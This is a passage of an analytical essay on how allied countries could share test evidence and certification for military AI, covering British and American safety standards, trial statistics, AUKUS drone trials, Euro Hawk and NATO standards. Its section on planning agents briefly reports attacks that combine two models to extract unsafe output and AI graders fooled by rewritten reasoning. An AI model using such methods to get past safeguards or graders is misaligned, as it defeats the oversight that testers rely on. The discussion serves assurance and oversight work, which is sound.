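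British engineers would start from Defence Standard 00-056, a safety standard. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, cites the 2023 edition. Under this standard, a risk rating alone doesn't show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The engineers must also list the further safety measures they could take and explain why they rejected any of them.

Suppose trials show that A's aircraft could kill civilians through a recognition error, though this is unlikely. The American matrix classes that as a Serious risk, which the proper authority can accept. Suppose also that a second camera would halve the errors for 1 per cent of the aircraft's price. A British duty holder could hardly sign off the aircraft without it. The American standard also calls for programmes to reduce risk, but "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", so an American authority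 might decline the camera if fitting it would delay the aircraft by a year.

The reverse can also happen. A British assessor might accept a case without the code analysis if the engineers showed that the analysis could not have found the faults that matter and offered better trials instead. The American record would still show a High contribution to risk until someone did the analysis or accepted the risk. So neither country can assume its own approval is stricter.

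The American standard is more definite than the British approach about which remedies count. It ranks them from removing the hazard, at the top, to warning signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, at the bottom, and advises programmes against relying on the bottom group alone where people could die. Doctrine and training cannot eliminate a hazard. For A, this weakens the case for the cheapest design discussed earlier, in which the aircraft contains B's firing mode and an order forbids A's crews to use it. A separate weapons module with no automatic mode would eliminate that hazard.

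One hazard log could serve both approaches if the partners set it up properly. The American standard requires a tracking system that records each hazard, the measures taken against it, the tests of those measures and the person who accepted the remaining risk. British engineers could build much of their argument from such a log. But the standard gives access only to the contractor and "the Government", meaning the American one, so the other partners would have to add access for themselves. They would also have to agree on how to define probabilities. Under the standard, "improbable" generally means less than one in a million, but each programme must document its own definitions. If A's engineers count per flight and B's count per vehicle seen, "improbable" will mean different things in the same log.

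### What the newer rules on AI add

JSP 936 adds requirements that the older standards lack, some of them similar to Japan's technical requirements. Engineers must test the AI across its whole operating envelope, including the edges, and show that it behaves safely when it encounters something outside that envelope. After retraining, they must test the old behaviour as well as the new, so British rules would require B's engineers to retest the model on ambulances after training it on a new tank.

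The directive also calls for three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to decide when to stop training. A separate team verifies the result with the third, which should come from a separate collection effort where possible. This suggests that partners in a joint programme could usefully split the work, with one country training the model and another collecting the pictures to test it.

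A model can score well overall and still fail on rare objects. If one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, a random test set of 1,000 vehicles will contain about two. A model that gets both wrong and everything else right will score 99.8 per cent. JSP 936 advises engineers to consider giving rare classes more than their natural share of the data. Partners should also report the score for each class separately.

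Where AI takes over a job from people or older equipment, British assessors may accept an argument that the new risk is no greater than the old one. That gives them a threshold, but only if they know how often the people made mistakes. Beyond that, the ministry expressly declines to offer a scale of dependability. It also describes its directive, JSP 936, as an "ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development, and it lets projects depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk. A partner told that a system "complies with JSP 936" should therefore ask which requirements the project departed from.

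The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why traditional comprehensive testing no longer works for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. Computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, most with no plain meaning a tester could check. Developers also change the configuration quickly. All of this makes it harder to generalise from particular tests, which is necessary for sharing evidence between countries.

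The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start, making sure each requirement is testable in practice, and using test results to shape how forces plan to use the system. It also recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a stated property. On the invented aircraft, engineers might prove that no release command can leave the computer without a valid approval message. They could not prove in this way that the vehicle in the picture is a tank, because nobody can completely define what a tank looks like in a camera image. A could share the proof about the release command with its partners with few reservations, as long as they fly the same software. The evidence about tanks is statistical and needs much more care.

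The guidebook deals with developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still building the system. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers later testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, both operational testing, in which ordinary troops attempt realistic missions, and live-fire testing. A partner who receives American results should find out which kind they are, because developmental tests may have used the manufacturer's best operators in good weather.

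### When A's results support B's claim

According to Richard and colleagues, test evidence supports a claim about a system in service only as far as the system tested, the conditions and the measures correspond to real use. When partner B relies on partner A's tests, the pass mark matters too, because B may want a different one. A's results support B's claim if the system, conditions, measures and pass mark all match B's, or if B can show that any mismatch makes no difference.

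Small differences in configuration can matter. JSP 936 gives the example of moving AI to a system with a different processor or different inputs, and requires engineers to analyse, understand and mitigate such differences. If B fits its own camera, the model receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. B may not have to start again, though. It could run a few thousand recorded scenes through both cameras and compare the model's answers, which would cost much less than repeating A's flights. If the answers agree, B can argue for using A's results, and any disagreements would show B where to test.

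**Conditions** include the weather, the ground, the mix of vehicles, the people using the system and the enemy's behaviour. If A's trials used operators with six months of training and 15 seconds for each target, the results are weak evidence of how the system will perform under B's supervisors, who have three seconds. If nobody in A's trials tried to fool the model with decoys or paint, the results are also weak evidence of how it will perform against an enemy who does.

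Differences in measures are the easiest to overlook, because both countries may use the same name for different things. Suppose A reports that the model mislabels a civilian lorry as a military vehicle in 1 per cent of video frames, but B wants to know how often a lorry becomes a target. If B's aircraft reacts to a single frame labelled as military, and a lorry appears in 50 frames, the chance of at least one wrong label is about 39 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. The true figure is likely to be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors are probably not independent. B can't calculate that figure from A's 1 per cent and needs the frame-by-frame records to do so.

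A different **pass mark** is the least serious mismatch. If country A accepts an error rate of 1 per cent and country B wants 0.1 per cent, A's evidence is still good but not sufficient for B, which can add to it.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the model is tested on 300 separate civilian vehicles and mislabels none. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1 per cent, the model would label all 300 correctly only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

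After *n* trials without failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing a limit of 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. Showing one in a million, the usual American meaning of "improbable", would take about three million, more than any flight-test programme could run. A safety case that gives such a figure for a recognition model must rely on something besides trials, perhaps several independent safeguards, and should show how their independence was established.

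This arithmetic is the best argument for shared testing. If A, B and C each run 100 error-free trials without sharing the results, each can claim an error rate no higher than about 3 per cent. If they pool the results, all three can claim 1 per cent without running more trials. They lose this benefit as soon as one of them changes the model. If B retrains it and repeats only its own 100 trials, B can again claim only 3 per cent.

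The partners should agree in advance what happens after a failure. One error in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent, and it takes about 473 trials with a single error to get back to 1 per cent. Testers under pressure may prefer to fix the fault, discard the earlier trials and continue until they have 300 without an error. This is legitimate if the fix created a new configuration and all 300 trials used it. If they changed nothing and restarted the count, the result no longer supports the claim of 95 per cent confidence.

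The 300 trials must also be independent. If ten lorries each drive past the camera 30 times on the same afternoon, they produce 300 results, but if the model always treats the same lorry in the same way, there have been only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure put the limit at about 26 per cent. A summary that reports "300 trials, no failures" would look the same whether or not the trials were independent, so B needs to know how many different vehicles, days and places they covered.

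### The same model over desert and coast

Even a correct and precise result may not apply to a partner that flies elsewhere. Imagine that the model fails on 0.5 per cent of vehicles in the desert and 4 per cent on the coast, where haze and buildings confuse it. A flies 90 per cent of its missions over desert and B flies 80 per cent over the coast. If each mission meets about the same number of vehicles, the overall rates are:

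- A: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%
- B: 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.3%

With a pass mark of 1 per cent, A's authority would approve the aircraft and B's would reject it, even though the model is identical and neither authority would have made a mistake. If A's report gives only the average of 0.85 per cent, B will underestimate its own error rate by a factor of almost four. If the report gives the two rates separately, B can easily calculate its own error rate.

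B should still check how precisely A has measured the coastal failure rate. Suppose A divided 2,000 trials in proportion to its own missions and recorded nine failures in 1,800 desert trials and eight in 200 coastal trials. Eight failures in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 1.7 to 7.7 per cent, so B's overall rate could lie between roughly 1.5 and 6.3 per cent, even if the desert figure is exactly right. A had no reason to measure the coastal rate more precisely, because it rarely flies there. If the partners had compared their plans before the trials, they could have flown 1,000 over each kind of ground for about the same money.

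The calculation also assumes that B's coast resembles A's. A fishing port with cranes and refrigerated lorries may be harder than an empty beach, and reweighting can't correct for conditions that nobody tested. B could fly a few trials at home to check whether the 4 per cent applies there. If it finds 12 failures in the first 100 vehicles, A's figure doesn't apply.

### What the AUKUS trials showed

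AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has tried sharing AI models. In April 2023 the three countries flew a mixed group of drones at Upavon in southern England, in a trial that Britain's defence laboratory organised. The drones worked together to detect and track military vehicles in real time. According to the British government's announcement that May, the partners exchanged AI models and retrained models while the drones were in flight. The government called both world firsts.

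A later trial in South Australia, TORVICE, tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under attack. Australian teams used electronic jamming, lasers and interference with navigation signals against British and American vehicles. Ordinary trials often leave out such attacks. Partners could reasonably share the work of staging them, since few ranges allow heavy jamming.

The trials established that the countries could connect their systems and pass models between them quickly, which is an achievement given how long the F-35 partners argued over software. The public announcements described what the machines did but gave no error rates, numbers of trials or pass marks, though the governments may well hold such figures privately. Nobody could work out from the published accounts how often the drones mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one, or whether an American model performed as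 well on a British drone as on an American one.

The retraining in flight is the most impressive part and also the hardest to assure. A model that changes between take-off and landing is two configurations, so detections from before and after the change should be counted separately. Each set may then be too small to prove much. JSP 936 would also require tests of the old behaviour after the update, and it is hard to see how engineers could do that thoroughly mid-flight. They might keep a fixed set of a few thousand pictures on the ground, run every new model through it within minutes, and send the update only if the model still recognises ambulances. That would catch large losses in recognition, but it could not replace trials in new conditions.

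### When the system plans and remembers

So far the shared AI has only recognised vehicles. Armed forces also want AI agents that plan, choose their own sources of information and hand tasks to one another. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a programme in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

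Richard and colleagues asked how far existing methods could support such promises. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices and identified what each practice assumes about the system. They found eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. The right-hand column applies them to an agent that assigns search areas to the three countries' aircraft.

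| What established tests assume | How the planning agent could break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | It invents plans, and two that look alike may differ greatly in danger |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | It decides which country's sensors and reports to consult |
| The connected systems are fixed | A partner adds a database after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step influences the next, so small early differences grow |
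| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts behave together as they did apart | One country's agent acts on whatever another's happens to write |
| A person can supervise | Agents pass tasks among themselves faster than anyone can follow |

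In the review's example of the first problem, an agent proposes moving two military units. Moving the first, a maintenance unit, does little harm. The second protects the main force, and the agent would move it an hour before the attack begins. A tester who puts both moves in the class "reassign a unit" and samples only one may never see the dangerous case.

The fifth assumption may cause partners the most trouble. Most rules on shared evidence, including those suggested above for the recognition model, rely on somebody noticing that the configuration has changed. An agent that has spent a month with B's forces has a different memory from the copy in A's headquarters, but both have the same version number. A's test results may no longer describe B's agent, even though nobody has modified it.

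Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "the planner is safe". They derive ten narrower claims to replace it and think that some could be supported as the methods mature:

- The agent is trustworthy in one limited role and setting.
- Testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps that led to it, even when the final answer looks fine.
- A separate program checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they happen.
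- Testers know how much the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

For the invented programme, a narrow claim might be that the planner never sends an aircraft over a border without a named officer's consent. Engineers can enforce that with a rule outside the agent. A's evidence for the rule would carry over to B as long as B runs the same checking program and every tasking order passes through it, even if the two agents had different memories, because the rule does not depend on what the agent remembers. Partners would benefit from stating their most important shared claims so that a rule outside the agent can enforce them.

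Claims about plan quality are much harder to share. Suppose A runs a scenario 50 times and gets two poor plans, then updates the system, repeats the runs and gets three. The difference could easily be chance. The review cites a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A single successful demonstration for allied generals therefore proves very little, and B should ask for the results of every run.

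The partners also can't treat separate national approvals as approval of the combined system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the figure doesn't predict how often a coalition's agents would fail together. But it shows that separate tests of A's agent and B's agent cannot replace a test of the two connected. The partners would have to reopen the assurance case for the whole system whenever a country added or replaced an agent.

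Connected agents may also share weaknesses. If all three countries build on the same commercial model, their agents may make the same mistake for the same reason. Clean results from three national test campaigns would then look like three independent pieces of evidence but be closer to one.

Testers increasingly use another AI model to grade an agent's work, because people cannot read thousands of long records. According to the review, such a grader needs its own validation. Its verdicts can change when someone rewords the grading instructions without changing their meaning, as partners would when translating them. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. A should therefore share the records of what the agent did along with the grades, so that B's people can check a sample themselves.

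The review relied on public documents, so it could have missed secret programmes that may have solved some of these problems. The researchers inferred the weaknesses from how agents and tests work and did not run trials to demonstrate them. Many of the proposed remedies come from recent papers, and nobody has tried them in a military headquarters. The researchers also left human supervision mostly for later research, which is unfortunate for A and B because their policies differ most there. Still, the problem of memory follows directly from how these agents work, and partners can plan for it now.

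One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests. The partners would periodically feed the same mission data to the frozen copy and the agent in service, then compare the plans. If A held the copy and B sent a weekly sample of its data, A would learn whether its test results still applied to B's agent. The partners would have to decide beforehand how large a difference should suspend the approval. Richard and colleagues identify that threshold as a main unsolved problem, so the first figure would be a guess that the partners revise with experience.

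## Accepting another country's approval

Even if A's test results hold for B's aircraft, an official in B still has to approve the aircraft. B's authority can repeat A's assessment, make its own assessment using A's results, or accept A's approval, which is called mutual recognition. Military aviation authorities already recognise some of each other's approvals, and their practice is the best available guide to what recognition would require for AI.

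Sharing test data differs from accepting an approval because when A sends B its test records, B's assessors still have to read them, judge them against B's criteria and decide whether to sign. In joint certification, assessors from several countries examine the same evidence together. The A400M transport aircraft went through a similar process. The EU's civil aviation regulator certified the basic aircraft, a joint body of the buying countries checked the military functions, and each country then issued its own military certificate.

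Under mutual recognition, only A's assessors examine the aircraft. B's authority has to judge whether those assessors are competent, whether anyone can overrule them to protect a schedule, and whether they would tell B about a fault. If they don't notice that the model mistakes ambulances for lorries, nobody in B will have had a chance to catch the error.

### How military airworthiness authorities do it

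In the European Union, one civil regulator certifies airliners for every member state, but each state certifies its own military aircraft. In 2008 the military authorities began to write common requirements through the European Defence Agency (EDA). These European Military Airworthiness Requirements follow the civil rules closely and cover, among other things, how an authority certifies a design and how it approves the companies that design and maintain aircraft. They are based on essential requirements in EDA's *The European Military Airworthiness Basic Framework Document (BFD)* (2022). That edition added essential requirements for uncrewed aircraft. The common requirements have legal force only in countries that have written them into their own regulations.

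Two authorities with the same rulebook may still apply it differently, so they also examine each other. The authority seeking recognition answers a standard questionnaire about its legal powers, independence, staff and methods. The other authority checks the answers against documents and may visit to watch the staff at work. It then records what it will accept, which might be design certificates but not approvals of repair workshops. Recognition need not be mutual, and the authority that granted it can withdraw it.

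Even then, national officials still decide whether to put the aircraft into service, whether to accept the remaining risk, and whether to approve the equipment and missions that only their own forces use. In the invented programme, this procedure could cover the airframe, engine and ordinary flight software without much difficulty. For the recognition model, the authorities would need to ask new questions, such as whether the other authority keeps its own test pictures and whether it can retest a model without the developer's help.

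### The NATO standard for uncrewed aircraft

NATO's *STANAG 4671* sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other traffic. NATO adapted it from European civil rules for small aeroplanes. Under the first edition, a drone that one country has certified to the standard "should have streamlined approval" to fly in the airspace of other NATO countries that have ratified it. This is weaker than full recognition because it covers only access to airspace, and countries may record reservations or add their own requirements.

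The standard sets a numerical target for catastrophic failures, which are mainly those that could end in an uncontrolled flight or crash and kill someone. Each kind of catastrophic failure must be less likely than one in a million per flight hour. Because the target applies to each kind separately, not to the aircraft as a whole, a design with ten possible kinds, each at the limit, could have an average of one catastrophic failure every 100,000 flight hours. Fifty aircraft flying 400 hours a year each would fly that many hours in five years.

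However, the safety target covers only failures in flying, so an aircraft that flew perfectly but bombed an ambulance by mistake would still meet it. The first edition excludes weapons release, radio link security, crew training, and any flight in which the crew cannot predict what the drone will do.

A and B could still use a provision that lets authorities certify a drone with dangerous military modes, such as weapon release, if engineers keep those modes robustly segregated from the basic aircraft while inactive. A could apply the same idea to B's firing mode. A's authority would then need proof that the mode cannot switch on by accident or through a wrong settings file, but would not have to assess how well the mode works.

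NATO has since written separate standards for some of the gaps. The *Katalog chinnih standartiv NATO*, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's list of NATO standards in force in August 2026, lists one for weapons on uncrewed aircraft and another for "sense and avoid", the ability to detect and steer clear of other aircraft. But NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), the later text of the airworthiness standard, still leaves out cybersecurity.

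Australia, which is not a NATO member, shows how much work can remain after a country accepts a common standard. Its Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) recognises the third edition, which leaves Australian assessors less to check, but only with additions on weapons, software, human factors and cybersecurity, among other areas. In *Certified Category UAS*, DASA asks designers of armed drones to consider extra interlocks against corrupted radio commands and a predetermined safe state for weapons when the link drops. DASA noted that around 2021 the standard lacked "a proven safety record" because designers and authorities had hardly used it. It accepted the standard anyway because experts had reviewed it for years and its civil origins were sound.

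### Euro Hawk

In the 2000s Germany needed to replace the crewed aircraft that collected its signals intelligence (information from foreign radio and radar transmissions). It chose an American drone, Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk, to carry sensors from the European company EADS. In January 2007 the defence ministry signed a contract worth about €430 million with a joint venture between the two manufacturers. The contract covered one trial aircraft, named Euro Hawk, and the ministry expected to buy four more.

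The US Air Force was already flying Global Hawk, and German officials expected to base much of their certification on the American one. But German certifiers had to examine the design themselves before they could approve the drone for regular flying. They needed detailed documents on the aircraft, its flight-control software and the tests behind them. By German accounts, the American side would not release some of these, and others did not exist in the form that German rules required, because the US Air Force had cleared the drone by a different procedure.

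Global Hawk also lacked an automatic system for sensing and avoiding other aircraft, which it needed to share European airspace with airliners. More documents would not have solved that problem, and neither would a certificate under the first edition of STANAG 4671, which does not cover sense and avoid.

The trial aircraft reached Bavaria in July 2011 and flew under a provisional permit in airspace closed to other traffic. By early 2012 officials knew that certifying the fleet might cost another €500 million to €600 million and could still fail. In May 2013 Thomas de Maizière, the defence minister, cancelled the purchase of the other four aircraft. Germany had by then spent more than €500 million, including money for sensors that the ministry hoped to reuse. The manufacturers disputed the reports of certification problems and their cost. Federal auditors criticised the ministry for underestimating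 the certification risk, and a parliamentary inquiry that summer examined who had known about it and when. Germany later considered putting the sensors on the Triton, a related American drone, but in 2020 it dropped that plan and turned to crewed business jets.

The American approval of Global Hawk covered American crews using American procedures. It did not establish that the drone could safely fly among airliners over Germany, even though American crews had flown it for years. The ministry, rather than the certifiers, made the worst mistake by signing a contract without first securing the documents that its own rules required. A, B and C could avoid this by having each country's certifiers list, before ministers sign the founding agreement, the evidence they need, and by making some payments depend on its delivery.

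### The FS-X fighter

Japan met a similar refusal early enough to develop a substitute. In the late 1980s Japan and the United States agreed to develop a fighter, the FS-X, from the American F-16. Members of Congress objected that Japan would use American technology to build up a rival aircraft industry, and in 1989 the United States tightened the terms, in part by withholding the source code for the F-16's flight-control computer. The F-16 is unstable by design and cannot fly without that software, so Japanese companies wrote their own, drawing on earlier experiments with a modified training jet. The new fighter first flew in 1995 and entered service in 2000 as the F-2.

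Japan's engineers ended up with evidence that no American official could withhold, because they had designed and tested the software themselves. They paid for it with extra development work, and the F-2 became a very expensive aircraft, though the software was only one of the reasons. Germany could hardly have done the same in 2012 with a finished drone built around American software. (The F-35 partners, who program their own mission data but never received the source code, fall somewhere in between.)

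A partner that cannot examine a shared recognition model could likewise train its own. With enough labelled pictures, this might be easier than writing flight-control software. But the other countries' trials would no longer provide much evidence about the model it was flying.

### Why partners withhold evidence about AI

Some training data is classified. A's pictures of enemy vehicles, for example, may reveal where its sensors were and their resolution. But without the pictures, B can't check whether testers reused some of them in the test set, or whether the training data included ambulances like B's own. Sharing only the finished model does not fully protect the pictures, because researchers have recovered pieces of training data from models. A could instead share a description of the data, with the number of vehicles of each type, the terrain and the season. B could then tell if the data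 included no ambulances in snow, but it couldn't detect labelling errors, such as 50 ambulances labelled as trucks.

Export controls can prevent partners from sharing evidence even when they all want to. American arms-export rules generally treat showing controlled technical data to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, and the recipient normally needs permission to pass the data to another country. If an American company supplied part of the model, A might need the US government's permission before showing C the test records. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing, but it excluded a list of technologies from the exemption.

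A developer may also want to keep its training methods secret from a partner country's national champion, since the two companies may compete for the next contract. If A's ministry bought only the right to use the model, it may not even have the evidence that B asks for.

Design documents would help B less with a neural network than they would have helped the Euro Hawk certifiers with flight software. B would gain more from running the model on pictures that B chooses. A may be more willing to allow this than to share its training data, although B could use the model's answers to train a copy if its use were unlimited.

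### Ways to check without seeing everything

The partners could appoint a laboratory whose staff hold security clearances from all three countries. It would examine the model and the data, then report its findings without revealing the secrets. Governments already do something similar for commercial computer security. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls, usually after tests by licensed laboratories. In 2014, however, the members limited automatic acceptance to the lower levels of scrutiny and to products covered by jointly written requirements. They also keep an exception for national security, which they would want to use for an armed aircraft.

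A laboratory is also subject to the laws of the country it is in and may depend on that country's money. If it reports only "pass", B has only replaced trust in A's authority with trust in the laboratory. Error rates for each type of vehicle and terrain would be far more useful.

B could also keep a sealed evaluation set, a collection of labelled pictures that A's developers never see. It would run A's model on them inside a computer from which neither side can copy anything, so both would learn the score without A revealing its model or B revealing its pictures. B could then compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from the model file, to check that each aircraft carries the model it tested.

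A sealed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. A model with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 300 vehicles right by luck. If A's developers submit 20 versions, each with that error rate and with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.951^20 ≈ 0.63). B should therefore limit the number of attempts and use new pictures each time.

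Another option is to certify the company's development process instead of the model. An assessor would check, for example, that the company keeps test pictures separate from training pictures, records every version and investigates errors. This exposes fewer secrets, and the certificate can stay valid when the model changes. But a careful company can still produce a model that fails on the coast. A process certificate would give B reason to trust A's test reports and perhaps run fewer tests itself, but it would not show how often the model misidentifies an ambulance. Airworthiness authorities use both kinds of certificate, approving the design company and then certifying each design.

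### NATO's promised certificate

In October 2021 NATO adopted its first AI strategy, in which member states committed themselves to six principles for the AI they develop or consider deploying:

- Lawfulness: they will develop and use it in accordance with national and international law.
- Responsibility and accountability: they will apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility.
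- Explainability and traceability: people can understand and review it to an appropriate degree.
- Reliability: it has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing and assurance cover those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: people can interact with it appropriately, detect unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: they will take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

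A and B could both accept these principles without changing their aircraft, because "appropriate levels of judgment" is as flexible as the similar phrase in the American directive. The strategy also allows for "NATO and/or national certification procedures", which does not specify whose certificate counts.

In October 2022 NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member state, to turn the principles into practical tools. One of its main tasks was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. According to NATO's summary of the board's role, this would be a process standard. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it once the board issued it, but member states could choose whether to use the board's tools. So even a finished standard would not have obliged B to accept A's certificate.

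The board first met on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) announced that the standard was due by the end of that year. The deadline passed without a public standard. In May 2024 Nguyen (2024), a NATO adviser, still presented standards and toolkits as the board's aims in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* and listed no finished standard. That autumn Matthew Johnson, a Pentagon official, said his team and NATO had together adapted the American responsible AI toolkit, which is not a certificate, to NATO's principles. The adapted version is not public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*.

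The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated in November 2026, lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion. McDermid's *Encoded Bias* (2026) describes a certification framework still in development and reports finding no overarching NATO standard for monitoring bias mitigation. NATO may have an internal version, but companies and partner countries cannot request certification under a standard they have not seen.

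NATO has made more visible progress on shared testing. Its revised strategy, published in July 2024, calls for the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. DIANA already had 182 such centres in 28 countries. The strategy also calls for a survey of testers and certification bodies, followed by recommended best practices. In March 2026, a NATO range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first testing campaign. In a separate 2025 plan, NATO promises "NATO standards of approval that build trust", but its public description of the plan does not commit any country to accept another's results.

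The test centres may do more for mutual recognition than the certificate would have, because partners can use them to produce evidence about a particular model, which a process certificate does not provide.

### The case for recognising AI approvals

Johnson told the audience that if another country has certified a model and its process is aligned with the American one, "we may not have to run it through our process". Recognition would save time and scarce testers, but B can rely on another country's certification only if several premises are true.

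For B to accept A's approval, a pass in A must mean roughly what it would mean in B. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* notes that all 32 NATO members keep responsibility for their own AI policies. Those policies can diverge. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes how Europeans assumed that American weapons would keep meeting the agreed principles, until the second Trump administration began to put speed first. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) favours shared standards with allies "where appropriate", which does not settle the difficult cases. The partners can avoid much of this problem by recognising particular findings instead of whole approvals. For example, B can accept A's finding that the model mislabels fewer than 1 per cent of lorries in open country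 but reject A's view of what error rate is tolerable.

A's authority must also be competent and free to refuse approval. For engines, B can judge A's certifiers by decades of accident records. Approvals of military AI have no comparable record yet, and a questionnaire about staff and procedures is a poor substitute. B could test the authority by sending it a model with several planted faults and counting how many it finds. A might resent this, but B would learn more from it than from a visit.

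B then needs grounds for confidence without seeing all the evidence. A sealed test provides some, but only for the conditions that B's pictures cover. It won't reveal a weakness that neither country thought to test, and secrecy makes such weaknesses harder to find because fewer people look for them.

B must fly the same system that A approved and use it in the way that A assessed. Fingerprints can confirm that the system is the same, but every retrained model has a new fingerprint and needs a new approval. Recognition would save partners the most work when updates are frequent, because three full national assessments a week are impossible. But that is also when A's assessors have the least time to do the work on which B relies.

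Finally, the effort saved must be worth the loss of independent checks. Suppose each authority misses a serious fault one time in ten. If all three assess the aircraft independently, they all miss it one time in 1,000. If B and C accept A's approval, the fault gets through one time in ten. Real assessors share methods and data, so they tend to miss the same faults. This makes the loss smaller but doesn't eliminate it. B and C could recover some of the protection by using the time they save to test conditions that A didn't.

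These objections matter much less for a model that predicts engine wear than for one that selects targets. A, B and C could reasonably recognise each other's approvals of the engine model after one authority has assessed another, as they would for ordinary aircraft parts, provided that normal inspections continue. For the recognition model, B should accept A's findings only for a named configuration and operating envelope, and only after a sealed test of its own. B should also make its acceptance lapse automatically if A withdraws its approval, and require A to report the withdrawal at once. Otherwise, B's crews could keep flying under an approval that A has withdrawn.

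## What interoperability standards settle and what they leave open

Even if B's authority accepts A's approval, B's operators can't fly A's aircraft until B's control station can exchange messages with it. Interoperability standards mainly address that problem, and do so fairly well. They give much less guidance on what B's operators may do with the aircraft once they control it.

### Four kinds of interoperability

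Interoperability, the ability of different forces and their systems to work together, can be technical, procedural, legal or ethical. Partners can have any one kind without the others.

| Kind | What it requires | How it could fail on the shared aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Equipment connects and exchanges usable data | B's station can't read the aircraft's messages |
| Procedural | Crews follow compatible drills and use words in the same sense | "Hold" means "don't fire" to A's crew and "stay over this area" to B's |
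| Legal | Each country's law allows its forces to take part | A's sensors find targets for B's veto-mode strikes, and A's law forbids helping with strikes that no person approved |
| Ethical | Each country can use the system, or its results, within its own AI principles | B passes C a target, and C can't find out whether any person helped to choose it |

A system can be technically but not ethically interoperable even within one government. In Project Convergence, a 2020 American exercise, engineers connected Army artillery to image analysis run by the intelligence agencies before anyone had reconciled the two organisations' AI principles. The AI reportedly found targets in satellite images and passed their locations to the artillery in under 20 seconds. The US Department of Defense's principles require that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. The intelligence agencies have no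 such principle, although their guidance tells them to identify who may stop a system. The artillery could therefore depend on software that nobody in its own chain of command could switch off. This did not necessarily break a rule, since the agencies might well have stopped the software on request and both sets of principles were only months old.

The gap can be wider between countries. French and Australian documents on trustworthy military AI emphasise national control, which for France includes being able to audit algorithms and training data. Read literally, the French position would stop French forces from using almost any ally's AI, because few allies would allow such an audit.

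### When partners have different AI principles

Suppose country B wants to know whether country A's system meets B's principles. Test scores won't be enough, because identical software can be easy to switch off in one headquarters and impossible in another, depending on who works there and what authority they have. A description of the staff and procedures would help, but some principles also concern the system's history, such as whether developers tested it throughout its life. A complete history would probably answer B's questions, but A would almost certainly refuse to share it.

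One remedy is for A, which already has the information, to do the checking. The partners would first agree on a list of systems and uses that each considers very unlikely to breach its own principles. A would then certify that its system belongs on the list, and B could use the system without seeing inside it. Each country could still build other systems for its own forces.

The list would sort systems by the risk of breaching a principle rather than the risk of doing harm. The American naval combat system Aegis, which several allies also use, can kill people, but it might qualify because its operators understand and control it well. Software that recommends officers for promotion doesn't kill people, but it might fail to qualify because of bias and because nobody can explain its choices.

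A, B and C could quickly list weather forecasting and the prediction of engine wear, but not B's veto mode, which A objects to on principle. The remedy saves the partners work on systems they were unlikely to argue about and leaves the recognition model's use in strikes to negotiation. It also depends on A's honesty and care. A has a reason to be truthful, because an ally that finds a false certificate will stop trusting A's other certificates, but B might never find it. B should also test the system itself where it can, for example with its own sealed set of pictures.

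### What STANAG 4586 lets a foreign operator do

STANAG 4586 is the NATO standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft. It defines the messages that pass between a control station and an aircraft, so that one country's station can operate another's aircraft even if different companies built them. The third edition, NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2012), had 509 pages. The 2017 edition, which standards catalogues now list as current, has only seven, so the technical detail has presumably moved to a separate document, which a founding agreement should name too.

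A draft of the third edition from NATO defines five levels of interoperability. Later editions may differ in detail.

| Level | What it covers | What B could do with A's aircraft |
|---|---|---|
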